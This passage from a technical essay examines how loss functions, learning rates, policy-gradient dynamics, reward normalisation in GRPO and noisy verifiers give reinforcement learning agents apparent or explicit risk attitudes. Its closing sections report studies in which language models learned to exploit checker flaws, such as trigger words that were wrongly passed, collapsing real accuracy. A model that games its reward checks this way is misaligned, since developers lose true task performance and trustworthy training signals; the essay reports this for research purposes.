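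Hafner and colleagues chose a categorical design instead for the critic, the network that estimates future rewards. It assigns a probability to each of 255 possible returns, called bins. This should make the mean easy to recover, but in the original version of January 2023 the agent averages the bins on the symlog scale and only then converts the result to ordinary units, which again gives 0.59. In the revised version of April 2024, the agent converts the bins before averaging them, which gives 10. The order of these two steps can therefore determine whether the same learned probabilities produce a cautious value or a neutral one.

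Even the original version undervalued only some gambles. DreamerV3 trains its policy on rewards and values in ordinary units, so the bias arises only when a single prediction covers several possible outcomes. If the imagined state already shows whether the gamble paid off, the predicted reward is accurate.

### Which designs keep the mean

Categorical targets preserve the mean if the agent averages them in ordinary units. When a return falls between two bins, "two-hot" encoding divides the probability between them so that their weighted average equals the return. The bins also have to cover the range of returns. If the highest bin were 20, a win of 100 would count as 20, and the agent would value the risky option at only 2.

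Pop-Art, a method from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), shifts and rescales all training targets to have mean zero and variance one. This change is linear, so it preserves the mean when combined with squared error. (Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of each small group, as some language model training does, is a separate case.) With Pop-Art in place of clipped rewards and errors, Double DQN did at least as well on 32 of 57 Atari games. The mean score rose by 34 percentage points but the median by only 0.4, so a few games account for most of the gain. Pop-Art performed much worse than square-root compression in Pohlen and colleagues' system, so preserving the mean does not guarantee better scores.

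Clipping and compression are still standard techniques. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) briefly notes that reward clipping introduces a bias, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an exercise on what information it removes. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3, which uses symlog targets, as a representative agent of its kind. These sources don't show how many working agents have a fixed point other than the mean. Whether an agent does depends on details such as the order of averaging.

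### Different learning rates for good and bad surprises

Some learning rules give more weight to negative errors, where the reward is lower than expected, than to positive ones. If the weight is three times as large, the estimate m for the risky option settles where 0.1 × (100 − m) = 3 × 0.9 × m, at about 3.6. The agent prefers the sure 5 once the ratio of negative to positive weight exceeds about 2.1.

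Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed such a rule in 2002 as a deliberate way to make agents sensitive to risk. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the rule multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A κ of 0.5 weights negative errors three times as heavily as positive ones, and a negative κ makes the agent risk-seeking.

Shen and colleagues treat this as a special case of a general method, in which the agent applies a utility function u to each prediction error before updating its estimate. If the reference level is zero, the estimate m settles where the average of u(payoff − m) is zero. When u is a straight line, m is the mean. Making the line steeper for negative errors gives Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule, and the Huber loss corresponds to setting u to the error clipped at the threshold.

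The method provably converges if the agent keeps trying every action, the learning rate shrinks suitably, and the slope of u stays between two positive limits. The Huber loss fails the last condition because its updates stop growing once the error passes the threshold, which makes the slope zero there. If the risky option paid 100 exactly half the time, upward and downward updates would balance on average at every value from 1 to 99, so the estimate would have no unique value to converge to.

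If a method applies a function to the error, adding the same amount to every payoff shifts the fixed point by that amount and leaves the errors unchanged. The effect of clipping or compressing rewards depends on the absolute size of the payoffs, so the same shift can change the agent's choice. The table shows the results for the running example when all payoffs are 100 times smaller or 100 points higher.

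| Learning rule | Estimate for the risky option | Choice | Choice with payoffs divided by 100 | Choice with 100 added to payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10 | Risky | Risky | Risky |
| Absolute error | 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 0.11 | Safe | Risky | Safe |
| Rewards clipped at 1 | 0.1 (safe option: 1) | Safe | Risky | Tie |
| Square-root compression | 2.6 | Safe | Risky | Risky |
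| Symlog, averaged before conversion | 0.59 | Safe | Risky | Risky |
| Negative errors weighted three times | 3.6 | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Four of these rules therefore switch from the safe option to the risky one when somebody merely counts rewards in hundreds.

### Unequal rates in people and simulated animals

Shen and colleagues had 30 people play an investment game to find out which kind of rule people follow. In each of 80 rounds, they chose three times how much to invest, from 0 to 3 euros, and each choice affected which market they faced next. Investing heavily earned 90 per round on average, while always investing little lost about 10. Seventeen people mostly followed the best path and six the most cautious one.

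A model that applied a curved function to the prediction error described participants' choices far better than one that applied the same kind of curve to the reward. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, the first model improved on ordinary Q-learning by 500 points and the second by only 23. Most participants were risk-averse for positive errors and risk-seeking for negative ones. This is strong evidence for one game, but the game was built to reward risk, so the same people may learn differently in other tasks.

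Niv and colleagues (2012) used the simpler version with two learning rates. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* describes their task, in which people chose between options such as a sure 20 cents and an equal chance of 0 or 40 cents. A learner whose negative rate is three times its positive rate values this gamble at 10 cents. Participants with larger negative rates chose more cautiously. But the hot stove effect can also make people with equal rates cautious in this task. A habit of repeating earlier choices can also look like a higher positive rate, so the fitted rates do not fully identify the cause.

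A curved utility for rewards and different learning rates for good and bad surprises can also shape risk attitudes together. In *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2021) used a model with both features to study 51 people.

In 2002, Niv and colleagues gave a different explanation for risk aversion in bees. They let the learning rules of simulated bumblebees evolve and found that the bees became risk-averse without a curved utility function, even when they had evolved in an environment without risk. This risk aversion was a side effect of learning well in a changing environment, so it is closer to the hot stove effect than to a fixed preference built into the loss.

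Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, simulated how unequal learning rates might evolve. Their agents repeatedly chose between two variable options, and those that earned more had more descendants over 5,000 generations. When the safer option was better, the negative rate evolved to between 0.63 and 0.93, while the positive rate stayed near its starting value of 0.5. In most tasks where the riskier option was better, the negative rate fell below 0.25.

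In a second simulation, each agent faced four tasks during its life. If the riskier option was better in at least one of them, the positive rate ended up higher than the negative one on average. This was still true when Homma and Takezawa added a tendency to repeat earlier choices to the model.

One possible explanation is the hot stove effect, in which one bad draw pushes an estimate so low that the agent stops trying the option. A small learning rate for negative prediction errors prevents this. The resulting optimism raises the fixed point of the estimates for variable options, but it also offsets the underestimates caused by sampling too little. The evolved agents still learned to choose the safer option where it was better, so their unequal rates did not amount to a general preference for risk. Making the rates equal would not necessarily have made their choices risk-neutral.

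### Is an attitude in the loss function apparent or explicit?

When a developer chooses a loss function for stability and the agent turns out to avoid risk, it is debatable whether the agent's risk aversion is apparent or follows from an explicit objective.

The argument for calling the risk attitude explicit is that the developer's intentions play no part in training. An agent with a κ of 0.5 behaves the same way whether its developer wanted caution or copied the setting from another program. An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises the expected clipped reward, so it is risk-neutral about clipped reward. On this view, the developer stated one objective but programmed another, and anyone could have found the difference by reading the code.

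But developers also use an objective to state what they want, and the developers of these agents wanted something other than what they trained the agents to optimise. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards only during training and judged their agent by the unmodified game score. Van Seijen and colleagues distinguish the "learning metric" that the agent optimises from the "performance metric" that measures success. The agents' apparent caution disappears when the points are divided by 100, so nobody who wanted a cautious agent would choose to produce it this way. When values are compressed and the environment is random, it is unclear which objective the agent is optimising, because Pohlen and colleagues leave open what its estimates converge to.

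The definition in the first section depends on the stated objective, so DQN's risk attitude is apparent and that of Mihatsch and Neuneier's agents is explicit. But an apparent attitude is not a sign that DQN's training is unfinished. As an agent with a Huber loss tries the risky option more often, its estimate gets closer to 0.11, the value that minimizes its loss.

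## Why agents may follow the median or the most common outcome

An agent whose loss function is minimized by the median keeps choosing the option with the highest median reward, however much data it gathers. An agent that averages its rewards correctly can make the same choices when it has little data, because a small sample of an option's rewards often contains only the most common one.

### Rare payoffs in small samples

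Suppose an agent tries the risky option of the running example (100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0) a fixed number of times. It compares the average reward with the sure 5 and always chooses the option with the higher value after that. After five tries, 59% of agents (0.9⁵) have seen only zeros, so they choose the safe option. The hot stove effect does not cause this, because every agent makes the same number of tries regardless of the rewards it receives.

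| Tries of the risky option | Agents that then pick the safe option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 19 | 14% |
| 21 | 36% |
| 50 | 11% |

The share does not fall steadily, because the number of wins needed to lift the average above 5 goes up in steps. One win is enough with up to 19 tries, but with 21 tries it gives an average of only 4.8, so the agent needs two wins.

The estimates are still right on average. After five tries, the 41% of agents with at least one win value the risky option at about 24 on average, which offsets the zeros of the others. But each agent acts only on its own estimate, and with up to six tries more than half of all agents estimate the option at 0, its median payoff. If the chance of winning 100 rises to 0.6, only 1% of agents pick the safe option after five tries, even though the payoffs now vary more. These agents respond to how often the risky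 option wins and hardly at all to its spread. When the rare payoff is a loss, small samples make agents look risk-seeking instead, as with the earlier option that usually paid 6 and occasionally lost 14.

People show a similar pattern when they learn about gambles by trying them. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev reported in 2004 that people who sampled the payoffs themselves chose as if rare events were less likely than they were. People who read a description of the same gambles tended to give rare events too much weight. Small samples are one likely cause, since someone who stops after a few draws may never see the rare payoff.

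More experience does not remove the effect if people recall only a few past experiences at each choice, as in Biele and colleagues' model. An agent that stored every reward but based each choice on five random ones would pick the guaranteed reward of 5 about 59% of the time, no matter how long it ran.

### Early commitment in policy gradient learning

A policy gradient agent can almost stop trying an action even without an explicit rule for stopping. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. If there are two actions and the agent receives reward r after taking one that had probability p, it raises that action's score by η(1 − p)r and lowers the other score by the same amount, where η is the learning rate.

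In the running example, each reward of 5 from the safe option makes that option more probable. A zero from the risky option changes nothing, while a win makes the risky option much more probable. On average these changes favour the risky option, because the large shifts from wins outweigh the frequent small shifts towards the safe option. Until the first win, however, the policy can shift only towards the safe option.

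With a learning rate of 0.1, which is high for payoffs of this size, 57% of agents that start with equal probabilities reduce their probability of choosing the risky option to 1% before their first win. An agent that draws only zeros tries the risky option just five or six times before reaching 1%, so the result is close to the 59% above. With a learning rate of 0.01, it tries the option about 56 times, and only 0.4% of agents reach 1% without a win.

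Agents whose probability of choosing the risky option has fallen to 1% can still recover. At the higher learning rate, a single win would make them almost certain to choose it from then on. But until they win, that probability keeps falling, so each tenfold increase in training length adds only about 2.3 tries.

### Baselines and the speed of commitment

Most policy gradient agents used in practice subtract a baseline, such as their current average reward, from each reward before the update. This leaves the average update unchanged and usually makes the updates less noisy. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline also affects how quickly an agent commits to one action. When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. A high baseline has the opposite effect, because most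 rewards fall below it and the agent shifts towards other actions.

In one experiment, agents chose between an action that always gave a reward of 1 and another that always gave 0, with a baseline of −1. Both rewards exceed the baseline, so even the worse action becomes more probable each time the agent takes it. The agents used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes after improbable actions. Across three increasing step sizes, with 100 runs each, the share of runs that ended on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22%.

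Chung and colleagues then compared baselines that give equally noisy updates. With three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while all 15 runs with the higher one reached the best. They also proved that the baseline with the least noisy updates can lead to the wrong action in a case where a noisier baseline always leads to the right one. In a simulated building with four rooms, agents with the lowest baseline settled on a behavior so early that they never reached any goal.

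Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a measure called the committal rate, which is how fast an action's probability approaches one if the agent happens to draw that action at every step. If the chance of trying something else falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, the chances add up without limit and the agent will try other actions again. If the chance halves at every step, the sum is finite and the agent may never try anything else. The plain softmax method behaves the first way and eventually reaches the best action. The natural policy gradient behaves the second way and can settle on any action, including the worst.

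Mei and colleagues also proved that, without outside information about which action is best, a method either reduces its remaining loss no faster than 1/t or sometimes settles on the wrong action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later showed that using the agent's own expected reward as a baseline lets the natural policy gradient reach the best action.

These results do not by themselves establish a risk attitude, because each action in Chung and colleagues' bandits always gave the same reward. The only randomness was in which action the agent drew. Early commitment makes an agent avoid a variable option only if the first few rewards from that option are usually poor, as in the running example. A baseline does not prevent this. With a baseline near 5, the safe rewards hardly change the policy, but each zero now counts as −5 and makes the risky option less probable.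 At a learning rate of 0.1, about six zeros lower its probability to 1%.

### Results with noisy rewards

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, when rewards vary, the plain softmax method still reaches the best action with any constant learning rate, provided that the rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same mean. The agent therefore cannot commit permanently to a worse action, but it can stay on one for a very long time. In the paper's simulations, which used four actions and ten runs for each learning rate, all runs succeeded at learning rates of 1 and 10. At 100, one run was still far from the best action after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were.

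In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) calculated how much reward agents lose through such delays. One of their examples is a choice between a safe option that always gives 0 and a better, variable one that gives 1 or −1, with a mean of Δ. Early on, a run of −1s can make the agent so unlikely to choose the variable option that it probably never does so again before training ends.

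With two actions, the critical learning rate is about Δ. If the learning rate η is below this value, the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of steps T, but if η is above it, the loss in this example grows at least roughly as fast as T^(1 − Δ/η). When Δ is 0.1, this lower bound is about T^0.5 for η = 0.2 and T^0.9 for η = 1, and the latter is close to losing a fixed amount at every step. Baudry and colleagues chose constant payoffs for the worse option mainly to simplify the proof, so the theorem does not show that agents generally prefer safe options.

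With more actions, the learning rate may have to be lower still. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studied a continuous-time version of the algorithm with two good actions, one slightly better than the other, and many bad ones. As the agent gives up the bad actions, the probabilities of both good ones rise, but chance makes one rise faster. By the time the bad actions have almost disappeared, the agent is nearly certain to choose one of the good actions, which may be the worse of the two. Avoiding this requires a learning rate of the order of the squared gap between the two, or 0.01 for a gap of 0.1. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) confirmed that similarly small learning rates are sufficient when the agent learns in discrete steps.

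Commitment can also favour the variable option. In Lattimore's continuous-time version, when a safe and a variable option have equal means, an agent that mostly takes the safe option seldom tries the other, but each try still changes its policy noticeably. An agent that mostly takes the variable option gets a noisy reward nearly every time, but these rewards hardly change its policy, because the updates shrink as the probability approaches one. The shrinking updates slow policy change more than the rare tries do. The equations imply that about two-thirds of agents become nearly certain to choose the variable option if training lasts long enough. The tendency to avoid variable options in the running example therefore comes from the combination of a rare payoff and a high learning rate, not from policy gradient learning as such.

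Similar failures occur outside bandits. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and losers get nothing. Some agents improved substantially and then fell to almost zero reward because they hardly ever sampled informative bids. Smaller, adaptive updates helped one type of agent, but some agents of another type still collapsed because they misjudged the value of future rounds.

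Large language models can narrow their behaviour in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that almost never fixed bugs in whole software projects. Within 30 training steps, its entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and it produced short, safe answers. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports that a research agent's entropy fell sharply while its reward was still below the level it later reached. The developers resumed training from an earlier version with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for variety. Low entropy means only that a model keeps doing the same thing, which could itself be risky, so neither result is a measure of risk attitude.

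### Payoffs that compound

So far, each reward has been added to the total. When payoffs multiply the total instead, the mean total can differ from the median even if the agent knows the odds exactly.

If each round of a bet multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, the mean grows by 5% a round, since the average of the two multipliers is 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so the median shrinks by about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the mean is about 131 times the original stake and the median is about 0.005 times the stake. Only 14% of runs are ahead at that point. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 wins, which make up about one in 60,000.

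*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses this coin-toss game to discuss what agents should maximise. A reward process is ergodic if the average over time in one long run equals the average over many runs at one moment. This game is not ergodic, because the average over many runs grows while nearly every individual run shrinks towards zero.

In this version, the agent starts with 100 and chooses what fraction of its wealth to bet. Mean wealth grows each round by 5% times that fraction, so an agent that maximises expected wealth should always bet everything. In a typical run, wealth grows fastest, at about 0.6% a round, when the agent bets a quarter of it, and shrinks when the agent bets more than half. After 100 rounds of betting a quarter, median wealth is about 1.9 times the starting amount and mean wealth is about 3.5 times.

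Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained on this game with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, lost money, though less than they would have by betting everything. The agents therefore maximised neither the mean nor the typical result. Small samples may explain part of this, since a training run is unlikely to include the extremely lucky sequences that make betting everything look best.

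The problem went away when the reward became the change in a transformed version of the agent's wealth, with the transformation estimated from data. For this game, the natural choice is the logarithm. A win at full stake then counts as +0.41 and a loss as −0.51, for an average of −0.05, so the reward no longer favors betting everything. With this reward, PPO learned a policy that increased the agent's wealth.

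Baumann and colleagues describe two other solutions that also improved results in the game. One adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the objective. The other makes the agent face the same choice many times within a training episode, so it experiences how its payoffs compound. Researchers have tried all three only in fairly simple environments. The first method uses the same transformation in every state, which may not suit more complex problems, and the second works only with a limited set of separate actions.

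### The case for keeping the expected value

Defenders of expected value can accept all these numbers and reply that the developer rewarded the wrong quantity. If extra wealth matters less to an owner who is already rich, the reward should reflect that. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth also bets one quarter. The transformed reward works the same way, since PPO still maximises the expected sum of that reward.

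*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that the policy with the best long-run growth maximises expected logarithmic utility when payoffs multiply wealth, and expected wealth itself when payoffs add to it. The paper belongs to a school called ergodicity economics, which argues that an average over imaginary parallel runs has little to do with what one person experiences. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, objects that the school has produced few testable predictions. This criticism of the school as a science does not settle which objective an artificial agent should have.

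The untransformed mean can also be the right goal if the owner runs many agents and shares the winnings among them. Suppose 100 agents each bet everything on separate coin tosses and divide their total wealth equally after every round. Their wealth then typically grows by about 4.9% a round, close to the growth rate of the mean. Adding up the results only at the end helps far less, because even a thousand separate runs are unlikely to include one of the very lucky ones.

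Another of Baumann and colleagues' examples is less convincing as a case against expected value. A delivery robot can take a slow, safe route worth 80 points per trip or a fast one worth 90 points, on which it has a 1% chance of being destroyed. The fast route averages about 89 points per trip, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be lost. The mistake is to average over single trips when the robot has many to make. An agent that maximises its expected total over all trips already accounts for the risk of losing the robot. For 23 trips or more, always using the safe route gives a higher expected total than always using the fast one, because a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips.

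The coin toss has no such solution, since betting everything gives the highest expected wealth over any number of rounds. Mathematics alone cannot settle whether a tiny chance of enormous wealth is worth near-certain ruin, so whoever trains the agent has to decide. The logarithm of wealth is a reasonable objective for an owner with one fortune and many rounds to play, but it is still explicitly risk-sensitive with respect to money.

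### Maximising a median on purpose

A thesis from the University of Tartu, *Alternatiiv keskväärtuse maksimeerimisele* ("An alternative to maximising the expected value"), adopts such a goal deliberately. It starts from the fact that the policy with the highest expected reward can be very likely to do much worse than another policy. For any probability p below one and any amount x, there is a problem in which it does worse by more than x with probability greater than p.

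Suppose one option always pays 1,001 and another pays 300,000 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0. The second has the higher mean, 1,500, so an agent that maximises the mean chooses it, even though it pays 1,001 less than the first in 99.5% of cases. The thesis defines a "smoothened median" of the total reward and proves that policies that maximise it do not have this weakness.

The ordinary median ignores how bad the worse half of the outcomes is. An option that pays 6 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses a million has a median of 6, so an agent that maximised the median would choose it over a sure 5. In the running example, the same agent would take the 5 no matter how much data it had. Loss functions that are minimised at the median and rewards based on a majority vote, which favour a language model's most common answer, can both produce the same choice without anyone intending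 it.

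## Reinforcement learning of language models with noisy rewards

A language model can write many answers to the same prompt because it picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a person or a program scores them, and a policy gradient update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score usually covers a whole answer, so *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as a small bandit whose arms are the model's recurring ways of solving the problem. A risk attitude would be a preference between these strategies, for example between a routine method that always earns partial credit and a shortcut that rarely works but earns full marks when it does.

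### Where the noise enters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and choose the better one. Raters often disagree, and if each answer were judged by a new rater, these disagreements would mostly be fresh noise. But training requires far more judgements than people can give, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model always gives the same score to the same prompt and answer, so its mistakes, including any that come from inconsistent raters, are frozen errors.

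These errors can be large. In *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, Byun and Perrault (2024) report that a reward model for summaries gave two empty summaries very different scores. One scored 6.66, higher than the 6.13 average for summaries from their trained model. They warn that the errors can grow during training, as the model's answers become less like those the reward model learned from.

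For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic checker instead. It compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such checkers. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as checkers tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, such a checker accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

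### Errors that preserve the ranking and errors that do not

Suppose a checker passes every wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and fails every correct one with probability ρ₁, whatever else the answer contains. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the expected reward is then

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward + ρ₀

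A strategy that is right more often therefore passes more often, as long as the two error rates sum to less than one. With ρ₀ at 10% and ρ₁ at 20%, a strategy that is right 60% of the time passes 52% of the time, and one that is right 40% of the time passes 38% of the time. If the rates sum to one, all strategies pass equally often, and if they sum to more, the ranking reverses. The factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is Youden's index, or J.

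The ranking can change if the error rates differ between strategies. Suppose the checker passes 20% of wrong answers, but fails 45% of correct answers written as decimals and 5% of those in the standard format. A strategy that is right 60% of the time and writes decimals passes 41% of the time. A strategy that is right 40% of the time but uses the standard format passes 50% of the time, so training favours it.

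This is a bias, not a risk attitude. With pass-or-fail rewards, the mean determines the whole distribution: any option with a mean of 0.3 gives a reward of 1 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. Two options with the same mean therefore have the same spread, so a risk attitude can't favor either one. A single choice between a safe and a risky option needs at least three sizes of reward, such as the 0, 5 and 100 in the running example.

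Even when a checker marks every final answer correctly, its reward is a noisy measure of the reasoning, because unsound reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), training favours sound reasoning on average whenever it is more likely than unsound reasoning to give a correct answer.

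### How GRPO can reverse a preference

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common policy gradient method for language models. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean works like the baselines in the previous section, so the update favours answers with a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group advantages of a similar size, but removes information about how large the rewards were. If one answer in a group of eight succeeds and the others get 0, the successful answer has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether its reward was 1 or 100.

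In the running example, this can move the model towards the worse option. Suppose a group contains four safe answers, which each get 5, and four risky ones, which each get 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the sum over the four risky answers determines whether the update makes the risky option more probable (if the sum is positive) or less probable (if it is negative).

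| Wins among the four risky answers | Probability | Group standard deviation | Risky sum without division | Risky sum with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 2.5 | −10 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 29% | 32.2 | +40 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 5% | 41.9 | +90 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 46.5 | +140 | +3.0 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 47.5 | +190 | +4.0 |
| Expected value | | | +10 | −2.1 |

Without the division, the rare wins outweigh the frequent zeros and the model moves towards the risky option. In a group without a win, the rewards differ only by the small gap between 5 and 0. The division inflates this gap, so such a group counts for more than a group with a win. On average, the model therefore moves towards the safe option, which has half the mean payoff. The expected sum is negative for every mix from one to seven risky answers, so further training does not reverse this.

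The division does not penalise variance as such. If the risky option's payoffs varied symmetrically around 5, its positive and negative advantages would cancel on average. When its losses are rare but large, the division favours it. Suppose the risky option pays 6 with probability 0.95 and −14 otherwise, for a mean of 5, and the safe option pays 5.5. With four answers of each kind, the risky answers' advantages have an expected sum of −1.0 without the division and +3.0 with it. In both examples, the division moves the model towards the option that usually pays more.

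The effect also depends on group size. With equal numbers of safe and risky answers in the running example, the average update still favours the safe option in a group of 32, but favours the risky one in a group of 64, because a group that large nearly always contains a win. In an extremely large group, the standard deviation would be almost the same every time, and dividing by a constant cannot change the direction of the update.

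Reward noise can have the same benefit as a larger group. If we add fresh, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 30 to all eight rewards, the expected sum for the risky answers changes from −2.1 to about +0.15. The noise makes the standard deviation large even in groups without a win, so dividing by it shrinks the gap between 5 and 0. Noise does harm when all the answers are equally good, because the division then inflates even tiny scoring errors to the size of real differences.

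Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, omits the division by the standard deviation, as Gupta and Joshi describe. It also omits a separate adjustment for answer length. In the running example, its expected sum would be +10, so it would favour the risky option.

### What changes when answers only pass or fail

With pass-or-fail rewards, this reversal cannot occur. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several training methods maximise the average, over all questions, of a function h(p), where p is the model's probability of answering a question correctly. For the basic policy gradient method, h(p) is p itself. For a method that trains only on correct answers, it is close to the logarithm of p. For GRPO, it is close to

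h(p) = 2 arcsin(√p)

The formula follows from GRPO's expected update, which is the gradient of p divided by the reward's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). This equals the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives another proof and notes that finite groups only estimate the true mean and standard deviation. Davis and Recht also derive the exact function for finite groups, which increases with p as well. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that GRPO rescales the ideal update without changing its direction. For a single question, the best policy is therefore the same with or without the division.

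With several questions, the division changes their relative weight. A small improvement counts about five times as much on a question with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate. The arcsine function is concave below 50% and convex above it, so GRPO can favour an even spread of success across questions at low success rates and an uneven spread at high ones. For example, the arcsine objective ranks 30% on each of two questions above 10% on one and 50% on the other, but it ranks 50% on one and 90% on the other above 70% on each. This resembles a risk attitude, but the spread is between questions and not in the outcome of a single choice. Davis and Recht point out that a sufficiently flexible model would eventually answer everything correctly under any of these objectives, and they see no reason to prefer any of the functions to p itself.

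Some developers instead choose an objective that rewards variety, such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If the answers are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single answer is correct. When k is 8, a model that is right half the time on each of two questions scores 99.6%, while one that always solves the first and never the second scores 50%. One motive for such an objective is a finding, cited by Rad and colleagues, that training can improve a model's first answers while making it less likely that any of a large number of answers is right. Davis and Recht give a recipe for turning a chosen function into advantages, which reproduces pass@k exactly if the group has at least k answers.

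When rewards come in different sizes, the corresponding objective is the expected best reward among k answers, which is explicitly risk-seeking. An option that pays 100 with probability 0.03 has a mean of 3, but the better of two tries averages 5.9. With k = 2, an agent trained on this objective would prefer that option to a guaranteed 5. Plain GRPO has no such term in its stated objective, so any risk-seeking behavior it produced would be only apparent.

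### Experiments with noisy checkers

Rad and colleagues combined the bandit view with GRPO to predict how random checker errors affect learning. If p now stands for the probability of a wrong answer, their basic equation for its rate of change is

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python tasks and added random errors to the test results. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

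They conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their formulas for late training imply longer delays. With perfect rewards, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t if the checker sometimes fails correct answers. If the checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7, and the formulas imply that the model needs about three times as long to reach 1% wrong answers and nine times as long to reach 0.1%. A training run with a fixed budget can therefore end at a lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, final accuracy in this experiment was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% without noise.

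Other results in their survey also show that models can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment, the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed throughout training, yet Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But this tolerance varies between models. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

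Errors that depend on the form of the answer can do more harm. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a checker that passed 20% of wrong answers and failed 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% during training. The same model reached more than 31% when Cai and colleagues corrected the updates for the error rates, so the rewards still contained useful information. A correct answer in either format was more likely to pass than a wrong one, so these rates alone do not explain why accuracy fell. The model may have moved towards strategies that produced the favoured format but were right less often, as in the decimal example.

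Reward errors do the most damage when a model can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested deliberately designed errors on simple tasks and found that the overall error rate and J predicted the results poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", and stopped improving at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening word "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from using it. A lower average reward explains this last result as well as caution about an unreliable reward does.

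Errors in real test suites can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a preregistered study of weak programming tests that pass some faulty code. Training did not increase the share of wrongly passed answers in any of its three model families. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20. Results varied somewhat between tasks, and nearly half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, mostly in tasks where the problem was predictable in advance.

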